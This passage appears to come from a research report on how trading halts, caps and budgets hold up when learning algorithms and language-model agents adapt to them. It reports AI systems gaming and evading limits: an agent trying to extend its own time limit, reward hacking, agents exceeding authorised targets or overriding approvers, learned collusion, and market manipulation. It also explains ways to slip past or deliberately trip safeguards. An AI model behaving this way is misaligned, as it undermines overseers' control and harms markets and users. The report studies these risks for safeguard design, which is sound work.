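In a hypothetical example, two robots each earn 10 if they lift a box together, but a robot that tries to lift it alone earns nothing. Either can instead work alone for 6. An operator stops the second robot half the time. The first robot is never stopped and uses Q-learning, but it records only its own actions. Lifting earns it 10 on half its attempts and 0 on the others, so it estimates the value of lifting at 5 and chooses to work alone for 6.

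If the first robot records both robots' actions, it keeps separate estimates for the case where both lift (reward 10) and the case where it lifts but the other stops (reward 0). Interruptions change how often each case occurs, but not its value.

El Mhamdi and colleagues call a group of agents dynamically safely interruptible if the agents never stop exploring all combinations of actions and interruptions don't change the average update an agent makes from a given starting point. They proved that a group whose agents observe everyone's actions meets this definition if the agents keep exploring and their update rule doesn't depend on interruptions. Those conditions are not enough for agents that see only their own actions, so El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that each agent discard every experience in which any agent was interrupted, which requires a signal announcing the interruptions.

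Competing traders are much closer to the robots that record only their own actions. If a bank's risk manager shuts down its market-making program, other firms' programs detect that the bids have disappeared but get no signal explaining why. They would treat the loss of liquidity as normal market behavior when prices fall and would learn to sell earlier, even if no exchange had halted trading.

### Learning under a cap

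Unlike a pause, an exposure cap takes effect only when the program would otherwise exceed it. Engineers often use constrained reinforcement learning to train a program to respect a cap. This method searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping a specified quantity below a limit.

Suppose a trader who holds *x* thousand contracts expects a profit, in millions of dollars, of 10*x* − *x*²/2. The second term grows because bigger positions cost more to build. Without a cap, the best position is 10,000 contracts, with a profit of $50 million. Under a cap of 6,000, the best position is 6,000, with a profit of $42 million. If a cap is below the position a trader would prefer, and profit rises steadily up to that position, her best choice is to hold the maximum the cap allows.

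A common training method replaces the cap with a penalty. The program maximises its profit minus a multiplier, *λ*, times the amount by which its position exceeds the cap. Training starts with *λ* at zero, raises it while the position is above the cap, and lowers it while the position is below. For a given *λ*, the best position is 10 − *λ* thousand contracts, so *λ* rises to 4 and the program settles at 6,000.

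The final value of the multiplier is the rate at which the trader's profit would rise if the cap were raised. At that rate, another thousand contracts would add about $4 million, but the actual gain would be $3.5 million because each extra contract adds less profit than the one before. If the cap were 10,000 contracts, the multiplier would be zero and there would be no reason to get around the cap.

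The multiplier therefore also predicts evasion. Suppose another exchange lists the same contract without a cap, and trading there costs an extra $1 million per thousand contracts. A trader capped at 6,000 on the first exchange would add 3,000 on the second, because each extra thousand up to that point brings in at least $1 million. Her profit would rise to $46.5 million. Amaranth did much the same on ICE after NYMEX ordered it to cut its position. A learning program that could trade on both exchanges would find this trade as easily as any other profitable one, unless its cap applied to its combined position.

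Constrained methods also usually limit an average. A program with an average budget of $5 a task can spend $50 on one task and nothing on the next nine. A hard limit of $5 on each task prevents that.

The penalty for a breach matters too when the program can't control its position exactly. Suppose it ends up 1,000 contracts above its target a quarter of the time and 1,000 below a quarter of the time, and pays a fixed fine whenever it exceeds 6,000. Its average profit after fines, in millions of dollars, would be:

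| Fine for each breach | Target 10,000 | Target 6,000 | Target 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 41.75 | 39.75 | 37.25 |
| $12 million | 37.75 | 38.75 | 37.25 |
| $20 million | 29.75 | 36.75 | 37.25 |

With the smallest fine, the program does best by ignoring the cap, because the fine is the same however large the breach. With the middle fine it aims for the cap, and with the largest it keeps a safety margin. So learners may trade right up to a cap, stay well below it or exceed it, depending on how the cap is enforced. If a cap only rejects further orders, they have no reason to leave a margin.

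### Halts in artificial markets

The examples so far show what a learner should do if it learns well. Researchers can use simulated markets to see what happens when many programs interact, and can run them with and without a rule, as in the laboratory experiments.

Mizuta and Yagi (2023) compared a price limit with a circuit breaker in a simulated market, where 1,000 traders trade one stock with a true value of 10,000. Each trader predicts the price from its gap to the true value, its recent trend and random noise, and orders one share at a time. For a while, 15% of orders turn into mistaken sales at whatever price buyers will pay. Traders whose losses grow too large then start selling too, as investors with stop-loss orders do.

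The price limit and the circuit breaker both compare the current price with the price some number of orders earlier. The price limit moves any order outside the allowed range to the edge of that range. The circuit breaker temporarily stops all orders when the price reaches the edge. Mizuta and Yagi ran each setting 100 times, with the same random numbers across settings, and measured how far the price fell. When the range was too wide to matter, the price fell by 2,054.

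| Price compared with its level | Allowed move | Average fall, price limit | Average fall, circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 orders earlier | 100 | 315 | 315 |
| 2,000 orders earlier | 20 | 302 | 207 |
| 1,000 orders earlier | 100 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 1,000 orders earlier | 200 | 2,194 | 1,954 |

The price limit and the circuit breaker work equally well in the first row, and the circuit breaker works better in the others. The difference comes from how long unfilled orders stay in the book, which is a period of 10,000 orders in this market. Under a price limit, sell orders pile up at the floor. If the floor moves down before they expire, they stay at the old price while more pile up at the new one. Buyers then have to get through all these sell orders before the price can rise. In the last row, the price fell further than it would have without a limit.

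To check this explanation, Mizuta and Yagi also ran a version that cancelled orders outside the range instead of moving them to the edge. In the second row's setting, the price limit's disadvantage shrank from 95 to 3. They point out that this version is unrealistic, because real investors would know that orders beyond the limit get cancelled and would place them exactly at the limit, rebuilding the wall. The simulated traders can't adapt this way because they follow fixed rules. They also don't sell early when a halt is near, so the model can't produce a magnet effect.

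The mistaken orders and loss-driven sales also run out over time, even while trading is stopped, so a halt in this market works by waiting for them to end. Mizuta and Yagi limit their preference for the circuit breaker to single stocks and to falls that start with mistaken orders.

### Learners in artificial markets

Other simulations include learning algorithms but no trading halts. In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, Dicks and Gebbie (2022) put one Q-learning program into a simulated order book, where it had to learn how to split a large order over time to complete it at low cost. Its inputs included the gap between the best bid and offer. Versions that distinguished fewer market conditions learned faster and came to trade sensibly. The program's order-splitting changed the tendency of prices to keep moving in the same direction, but the typical price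 impact of a trade kept its shape.

This shows that a simple learner can discover splitting, one of the four responses to a threshold, by learning to trade well. If pauses cost it money, a program trained this way in a market with Limit Up-Limit Down would probably sell slowly enough to avoid reaching the band, without understanding the band's purpose.

Deliberately tripping a safeguard is harder to learn than avoiding one. A program that trains on recorded prices can't discover manipulation, because its own orders don't change the record. To learn it, the program has to trade in a market that reacts to its orders, simulated or real.

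*Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a trading program would discover manipulation by itself. The program was a genetic algorithm, which tests many candidate strategies, keeps the most profitable and combines or alters them to make the next batch. Mizuta gave it profit as its goal and did not steer it toward manipulation, but it found that manipulation was the best available strategy in the simulated market. The study shows that an algorithm can learn to manipulate a market without its programmer intending it to. The same strategy might not be profitable in a real market, which has surveillance, rivals and far more noise.

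### Learned collusion

Manipulation becomes cheaper if several traders share the work. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated informed traders that use Q-learning. The programs learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intention to collude.

Two trading programs can both make more money if they both buy less. Suppose they know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and the price rises by $1 for every 3,000 shares they buy between them. If each does the best it can against the other, each buys 1,000 shares, the price rises by 67 cents and each makes $333. If each buys only 750, the price rises by 50 cents and each makes $375. But a program that knows its rival will buy 750 can make $422 by buying 1,125, so both will keep to 750 only if something discourages them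 from buying more.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms. In the first, the programs learn price-trigger strategies. Each holds back while the price stays where mutual restraint would put it, and trades aggressively for a while after the price suggests that someone has bought too much. This appeared only when prices were not very efficient and there was little random trading to obscure the signal. The second is a shared flaw in learning. If a program trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck, it lowers its estimate of that strategy and rarely tries it again, so it never corrects the mistake. If all the programs learn in this way, they all end up trading cautiously. This persisted even when random trading was heavy.

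In the first mechanism, the programs learned to change their behaviour when the price crossed a threshold that nobody had set for them. A threshold published by an exchange is easier to coordinate on, as it was for the large investors in Shenzhen who pushed shares to their upper limit. The same restraint could also calm a market. If the sellers at $94 learned to hold back, each would earn $93 instead of $91.25. But they would need to face the same situation very many times to learn this, and halts are rare for most securities.

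A later project by Dou and Goldstein is more relevant to safeguards. It shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). South Korea's leveraged funds have to trade that way every day, and investors with stop-loss orders sell when prices fall. A speculator who could start a fall cheaply could rely on selling by these funds and investors to push prices down to a safeguard's threshold.

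### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, raised this possibility in May 2024. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall examined how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Reuters (2024) quoted Hall's warning that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". Hall was referring to "deep trading agents", partly autonomous strategies that can change as they run and that their owners only partly understand.

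Gizmodo describes a later report in which the committee considered whether autonomous programs might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it. The committee also worried that firms relying on a few similar models would trade alike. The sellers at $94 illustrate this second concern, because together they cause a halt every time even though no program is trying to.

On 11 November 2026, Hall gave another speech, "Principals and Agents", at a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Hall warned that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, make market swings larger and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

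The evidence for these three warnings varies in strength. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations produced collusion directly. Mizuta's program shows that a learning algorithm can discover that moving prices is profitable. That is a step toward amplifying a shock, but it doesn't show that an algorithm would do so in a real crisis. The Italian order fee reduced the number of standing orders, which shows how much liquidity can depend on a few fast firms, but those firms were responding to a charge and may not have used learning algorithms.

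Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier makes a broader argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium. He describes an "asymmetric understanding" in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to predict the agents. This goes further than the Lucas critique, under which a regulator could still hope to work out how people would respond to a new rule. Brunnermeier argues this rather than testing it experimentally. His argument is weakest for simple learners with clear goals, because anyone can calculate their response to a halt in advance, as with the seller at $94. It is stronger for large systems, such as traders built on language models.

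### An experiment with and without a halt

None of the simulations described here has both trading halts and traders that can learn. Mizuta and Yagi include only the halts, and the other simulations include only the learning traders. A direct test would train the same learning program in two copies of a simulated market that use the same random numbers and differ only in that one halts trading after a 7% fall.

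The main measurement would be how much the program has sold by the time the price is down 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% in each copy. More selling in the copy with the halt would be a learned magnet effect, and the comparison would avoid the selection problem in studies of real prices. Comparing how fast the price falls from 6% down to 7% down in each copy would show whether that selling affects other traders.

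Moving the trigger to 5% and training again would show whether the program responds to the rule or just to falling prices. Running the test with one learner and then with fifty would show whether the sellers' dilemma at $94 appears without being built into the example. Researchers could test for deliberate triggering by giving the program a position that gains when trading stops, such as a bet on higher volatility, and checking whether it sells shares at a loss to cause a pause.

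As with human sellers, the outcome would depend heavily on how the market reopens. If the simulated price always reopened lower, the researchers would have taught the program to sell before the pause. They would have to fit the reopening to real data. The best data come from short pauses in single stocks, which happen often enough to measure.

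## How do language-model agents behave under halts, budgets and time limits?

Unlike a reinforcement-learning program, a trader built on a language model already has habits from its training text, so researchers can show it a market and record what it does without training it to trade. Wang and Saxena (2026) did this with three models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, then had hundreds of simulated traders act on the recorded answers in a market with a trading pause.

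### How three models react to a headline

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model judged 108 market snapshots three times. A snapshot showed a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, which the agent had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. The price change over five minutes ranged from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. Half of the snapshots also contained an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

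| Share of answers that were "sell" | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| No headline, price falling, position at a loss | 0% | 89% after a 6% fall | Up to 33% |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares in one order. Without a headline, Gemini often bought after a price fall if its position was new, and Luna didn't trade.

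Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold everything after a fake press release from 2000 that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. After a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 90%, while Luna almost always held and usually answered that the report needed confirmation. After a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, but this rose to 96% when Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". Gemini had probably recognised the original tweet, which would not help it with a new hoax.

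### From answers to a crash

The simulated market trades one stock, worth a constant $100, for an hour. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling 200 shares a second therefore pushes the price down by about $2.50, at which point the value traders' purchases match the sales. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, close to this estimate. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, which was meant to resemble the May 2010 flash crash, lowered it by 9.2%.

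Wang and Saxena then added up to 800 agents. Each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about the time a popular open-source trading agent takes to reason through one. It bought, sold or held according to its model's probabilities from the snapshots.

Adding 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's choices deepened the 9.2% crash to 17.3%, without any false news. The agents sold once their positions were losing money, and most of their orders arrived when the price was already low. Their investors ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if they had held. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and Luna agents didn't change the size of the crash. When the DeepSeek agents decided faster, once every minute, the crash deepened to 35.9%.

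The fake headline lowered the price more in proportion to its size. In a market without agents it lowered the price by only 0.1%, but with 200 DeepSeek agents the price fell at least 5% in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, the price fell that far in every run. Two hundred agents hold 60,000 shares, half the size of the sell program that the market had absorbed. But they sell within about four minutes, in blocks of 300, and in this market each share sold moves the price up to five times as far when volatility is high. When Wang and Saxena removed this volatility effect, 200 agents caused no crashes.

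### Why the pause never started

Adding Limit Up-Limit Down to the simulated market barely reduced the price fall after the headline. The rule never paused trading in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2% with the rule and 9.6% without it.

The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the band's five-minute average fell with the price. If a stock trades at $100 for a minute and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average is $96.80. The floor, 5% lower, is $91.96, four cents below the price. If the same fall took 30 seconds, the average would be $99.60 and the floor about $94.60, so the price would hit the floor on the way down.

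The real rule's reference price changes only after the average has moved by at least 1%, so its floor would lag a little further behind than this model's and might catch some of these falls. But Wang and Saxena compare their market to that of a thinly traded stock, which would probably be in Tier 2, where the band is twice as wide and so less likely to catch them.

The pause did start in the larger crash, about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 12.9% with the pause and 17.3% without it, so the pause removed a little over half of what the agents had added to the fall.

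### Freezing, stopping and selling

Wang and Saxena compared the pause with three controls that act on the agents instead of the market. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third control lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. All three run outside the language model, so nothing the model writes can override them.

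| Deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The freeze works against every shock, but hard limits and second-source checks have gaps. Hard limits take effect late after the headline shock because the agents sell before any of them has lost money. Checking a second source can't help when agents are reacting to the price.

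A stop-loss order uses the same 3% threshold as the hard limits but sells the agent's shares instead of stopping the agent. These sales made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and their sales pushed the next ones past theirs. Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares. Selling that many over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, but selling them before any value trader can respond would lower it by $48 even at the market's calmest setting, where each share moves the price by $0.0004. The freeze couldn't prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

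The freeze works partly because its trigger is very tight. In the model, it acts after a fall of roughly 0.2% in a minute, while the band allows 5%. The agents' ordinary trades can cause such a fall. In a calm hour, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Anyone else could also cause one by selling about 500 shares at once. This would move the price by 20 cents and probably freeze every agent in the market, which a rival might find worthwhile.

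### Agents that don't learn about the pause

The experiment can't show whether language-model traders would rush to beat a halt. The agents' choices were fixed, so they missed the pause's conditions only because of their timing and learned nothing about it. The snapshots included a 600-share position limit but didn't mention a trading halt, and the agent reacted to prices and news. A model instructed about the rule might have sold earlier to avoid being trapped, or spread its orders to stay inside the band.

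In one check that partly relaxed the fixed choices, Luna made a new decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, as it had with the recorded answers. This shows that the recorded answers were a good stand-in for live ones, but Luna still had no information about the pause.

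The size of the effect also depends on agents acting at the same time. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs instead of every run. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents. Both changes raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but crashes still occurred with enough agents.

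### Do language-model traders herd?

Herding can mean that traders copy each other, or that they react in the same way to the same information. Language models seem less prone to copying than people are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test originally designed for financial professionals. Each participant has a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have done. The models followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which participants ignore their own clues and follow the crowd, appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

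This is consistent with Wang and Saxena, whose agents never saw each other's decisions. They sold together because they had read the same headline and shared the same tendencies. When 400 agents each buy or sell 300 shares at random, their orders mostly cancel, leaving a typical imbalance of about 6,000 shares. If all 400 make the same mistake and trade in the same direction, the imbalance is 120,000 shares.

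*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that this second kind of herding grows with capability. In its simulated markets, more capable language models were more alike in making trades that failed to correct a wrong price. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair's errors are equally correlated, the correlation is about 0.7.

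Different instructions can make agents less alike even when they run on the same model. Wang and Saxena gave their agents five investor personalities, such as a value investor and a retiree. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the market then crashed after the headline in only 4% of runs, but with 400 it still crashed in every run. The momentum-trader personality also led Luna agents to sell when prices fell, which they had not done before.

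Evidence from agents trading real money is more mixed. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded crypto tokens for different users and all ran on the same model. They crowded into tokens that were attracting attention, but 92.9% of their trades took place in five-minute windows when agents were both buying and selling the same token. A window with 99 sellers and one buyer would count as two-sided, so this figure doesn't rule out lopsided selling. A survey, *Agentic Trading* (2026), argues that simultaneous stop-loss selling is a plausible risk of such agents but doesn't measure it.

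How much this matters depends on how many agents there are and what they hold. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Wang and Saxena calculate that in a market five times as deep as theirs, 1,500 agents, about 1% of Robinhood's total, would be enough for the headline to crash the price. All 1,500 would have to hold about $30,000 each of the same stock and make similar choices. Those conditions are hard to meet on an ordinary day, but easier in a popular stock when many accounts use the same few designs. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven designs with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

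### Time limits

Most language-model agents do work other than trading, such as writing software, and their limits are on time, money or the number of requests. In an early example, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported in 2024 that its AI Scientist, a system that designs and runs machine-learning experiments, had sometimes tried to extend its own time limit when an experiment ran too long. The company described individual cases but gave no rate.

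Agents seldom reach limits that are enforced from outside. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents had four hours to build computer models of living tissue. Only 4 of 225 runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached the limit, and none of 375 runs by the smaller GPT-6 Luna did. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, time limits stopped 12.6% of the larger model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3% of the smaller model's.

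Agents have more trouble when they have to keep time themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for stated periods, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them decide when to stop. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
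| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable, from Anthropic, mostly took as long as the task needed, and tended to overrun short requests and stop early on long ones. Astra's overruns were usually small, with a median of 15%. These results don't measure whether agents obey a limit, because the agents were given a target rather than a maximum and weren't penalized for missing it.

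Agents that stopped on time also hadn't always worked for the whole period. Among 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. The instruction to work for a full period encourages this when the task is short, because an agent that answers a question in twenty seconds has little to do for the rest of twenty minutes.

### Spending budgets and request limits

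Agents also do fairly well with a clear spending limit. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on assembling baskets of goods. When the customer stated a maximum, 85% of the baskets respected it. When the customer asked to spend "around" an amount, only 49% fell within the intended range, mostly because the agents spent too little. They seem to have treated the approximate target as a ceiling.

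Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a client's money to buy financial data from simulated sellers. Agents passed 304 of the 324 runs that mainly tested buying within a budget, but only 205 of 312 when sellers tried to cheat them. Paying twice and paying above the listed price account for 110 of the 175 failed payment runs, and exceeding the budget doesn't appear among the main causes. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again for a filing it already had, though it spent only $0.013 of its $0.024 budget. Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which develops the benchmark and operates the service they used to run the models.

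The budget also applied only to data purchases, not to the cost of running the model. On a separate set of research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 on data and $2.20 on running the model. A cap on purchases would have left more than 99% of that cost uncapped, much as NYMEX's position limits did not cover Amaranth's contracts on ICE, although here no agent had moved spending to avoid a cap.

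Some budgets fail because nobody enforces them properly. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent, with causes such as repeated retries and software with no spending cap. In 11 of the cases in the wider catalogue, an agent had handed work to several others that drew on one budget at the same time. If $10 remains and three agents each check the balance before any of them pays, each sees $10 and may spend $8, for a total of $24. Khan reproduced this fault in all 30 trials with a badly coordinated counter and in none with a correct one. The cases come from public complaints, so they show how overspending happens but not how often.

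Keeping within a budget also takes judgement about when to give up. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found that leading models were too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user. Training can improve this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents to plan around their remaining budget, but concluded that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

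Evidence on request limits is thinner. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, a cap on tool calls stopped 1.2% of the smaller model's runs. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied the related problem of whether an agent should repeat a request that has timed out. To avoid performing the action twice, the agent had to reuse an identifier when it repeated the request. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called another, irrelevant identifier a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two larger models made no mistakes with either wording.

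### Knowing breaches of other rules

Agents have broken rules about how to do a task more often than their record on time and money limits would suggest. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, looked for runs in which models got a high score without doing the work. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports this in 0.7% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on one set of software tasks and roughly 30% on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked.

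Later models show no steady trend. METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though at low absolute rates. After its agents went far beyond the scope of an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that sets difficult or impossible tasks. In that test, Sol without its usual safeguards exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures concern limits on what an agent may act on, so they don't measure how often agents exceed time or spending limits.

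### Strategy, confusion or a badly stated task?

Wording explains some of the failures. Agents failed half the time when the customer said "around" an amount, but complied in 87% of cases when the customer gave an explicit range. Luna's retries changed with the label on an irrelevant identifier. This suggests that these failures weren't part of a strategy for beating the limit, which wouldn't depend on such details.

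Other overruns come from confusion, especially about time. Language models have no internal clock and infer elapsed time from the record of their work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and similar cues from the record, the error in Sol's estimates of how long it had worked rose from 7% to a factor of more than five. An agent without those cues can overrun a limit unintentionally. When three agents overspend a shared budget, the bookkeeping has failed, and no single agent need have done anything wrong.

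Neither explanation fits METR's cases well. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR argues that training rewards high scores and so teaches models to get them by cheating. It is less certain about one task, in which models used forbidden operations but may have forgotten the instruction.

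*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) is the most direct test of whether agents know about a rule when they break it. It gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. Almost all violations came after the rule had appeared in the agent's work, and in most of the judged runs, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. But agents broke a rule more often when it was in an internal document than when the user stated it. This suggests that they knowingly put the user's request above the rule, but not necessarily that they planned to defeat the safeguard.

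For time and spending limits, the evidence points mostly to confusion, unclear requests and missing enforcement, with Sakana's report as the main exception. That could change when a limit keeps an agent from finishing a task. METR (2026) concludes in a progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Sakana's system also sought more time when an experiment was running over. An average over all runs would hide this behaviour. Only 4 of 225 Sol runs in *Morpheus.AI* reached the four-hour limit, so the breach rate would have been under 2% even if all four agents had tried to get around it. It is more informative to measure how often agents breach a limit once they have reached it, because they may, like traders, behave differently near a threshold than far from it.

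## How can a safeguard hold up once people and algorithms adapt to it?

Regulators can't stop traders from adapting to a rule, but they can try to work out the reply before they choose the rule.

### Working out the reply first

Suppose a regulator wants at most 15 halts a decade and chooses a 7% trigger because the market fell that far on only 14 days in a decade before any rule existed. If sellers rush once the price is within one percentage point of the trigger, and the rush always carries the price the rest of the way, trading will halt on every day the market would otherwise have fallen 6% or more.

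| Trigger | Halts per decade if nobody adapts | Halts per decade if sellers rush |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 | 40 |
| 7% | 14 | 24 |
| 8% | 8 | 14 |

The regulator should choose 8%. Economists call this situation a leader-follower game, because the regulator moves first and traders choose their best reply to the rule they see. Let *θ* be the rule, *b*₀ the way people traded before it, *b*(*θ*) the way they trade in reply to it, and *L*(*θ*, *b*) the total loss from halts, crashes and blocked trades. The regulator should minimize *L*(*θ*, *b*(*θ*)), rather than rely on past records and minimize *L*(*θ*, *b*₀).

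Regulators often set a rule and adjust it as new data arrive. Machine-learning researchers study this as performative prediction, in which using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. Repeated adjustment may never settle. If it does, it reaches a stable rule, which looks best given the behaviour it has produced but isn't always the best one. After a decade with the 7% trigger, the market has fallen 7% on 24 days, up from 14. A regulator who concludes that the market has become more dangerous might tighten the trigger to 6% and get 40 halts.

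Traders can also respond to the same rule in more than one way. In the earlier tipping-point example, sellers could all stay calm or all rush. A cautious regulator would judge a rule by the worse response, or remove that response by making it less harmful to be caught in a halt. The seller with two lots of shares, for example, had no reason to rush once she expected buyers to return during the pause. This is why a short pause that ends in an auction is the best-supported remedy for early selling, and the Spanish and German evidence fits it. However, two or five minutes may not be long enough for traders to raise cash, and giving them time to do so was one of the original reasons for halting a whole market.

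### Triggers based on volatility

A fixed price trigger gives traders a reason to sell before the price reaches it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* instead proposes halting trading when volatility reaches a set level, and finds that this reduces the extra volatility before a halt. The result comes from a mathematical model, and the paper calls it a first step toward a sturdier design.

Suppose an exchange squares each of the last ten one-minute price changes, measured in percent, and halts trading if the sum exceeds 3.5. A single fall of 2% gives a sum of 4 and triggers the halt. After ten minutes with no price change the sum is back to zero, so a nervous seller can gain by waiting. If trading instead halts after a 7% fall, a market that is down 6.5% is just as close to a halt after ten quiet minutes as before.

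The volatility rule doesn't stop traders from splitting a large price move into small ones. The squares of ten 0.5% falls add up to only 2.5, though the price has dropped about 5%. Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Harmonized circuit breakers*, worried that programmers would split orders to avoid a halt. The simulated language-model traders in the previous section got past a moving price band in much the same way, without trying to. Someone who wants a halt can also cause one by pushing the price up 1.4% and back down, which gives a total of about 3.9 with no lasting change in price.

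Fast triggers also make it harder to tell whether a rule is interfering with prices. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) study halts that trip immediately after economic data are released, when a price jump may be justified. They show that these halts make the usual statistical methods for measuring the effect of news unreliable.

An exchange can catch both sudden and gradual falls by using a dynamic trigger, whose reference price follows recent prices, and a static trigger, whose reference price stays fixed for longer. London's 3% and 8% limits for its largest companies worked this way. A share that falls 1% a minute never trips the dynamic trigger but trips the static one after eight minutes. The static trigger again gives sellers a fixed price level to try to sell ahead of, but they have little reason to rush if the pause is an auction of a few minutes.

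### Wider gaps between triggers

China's two triggers were so close together that ordinary movement could carry the market from one to the other. The gap a regulator needs depends on how much the market is likely to move in the rest of the session. For random price movements, the chance of reaching the next trigger before the close is:

| Standard deviation over the rest of the day | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 6 points |
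|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 69% | 23% |

The seller with two lots rushes once the chance of a halt passes 22%. With a two-point gap, she rushes on a fairly volatile day, and with a six-point gap, only in an extreme crisis. A gap of about 1.2 times the expected movement would be just wide enough to keep her from rushing on any day.

Wider gaps between halt thresholds therefore remove much of the reason to sell early after a first halt, but they do little to discourage selling before it. The evidence is a comparison of halts in only two countries, South Korea and China. Wider gaps also let a real panic go further before trading stops again.

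Subrahmanyam recommends triggers wide enough that normal trading doesn't set them off, and suggests they could depend on each market's volatility. That would suit countries like South Korea, where the sidecar's fixed trigger tripped often in 2026. But volatility usually rises during a crisis, so a trigger that widens with it would be loosest when prices are falling fastest. Setting the width each evening from the past month's price movements would avoid some of this problem, and traders would still know the trigger in advance.

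### Bands that let trading continue

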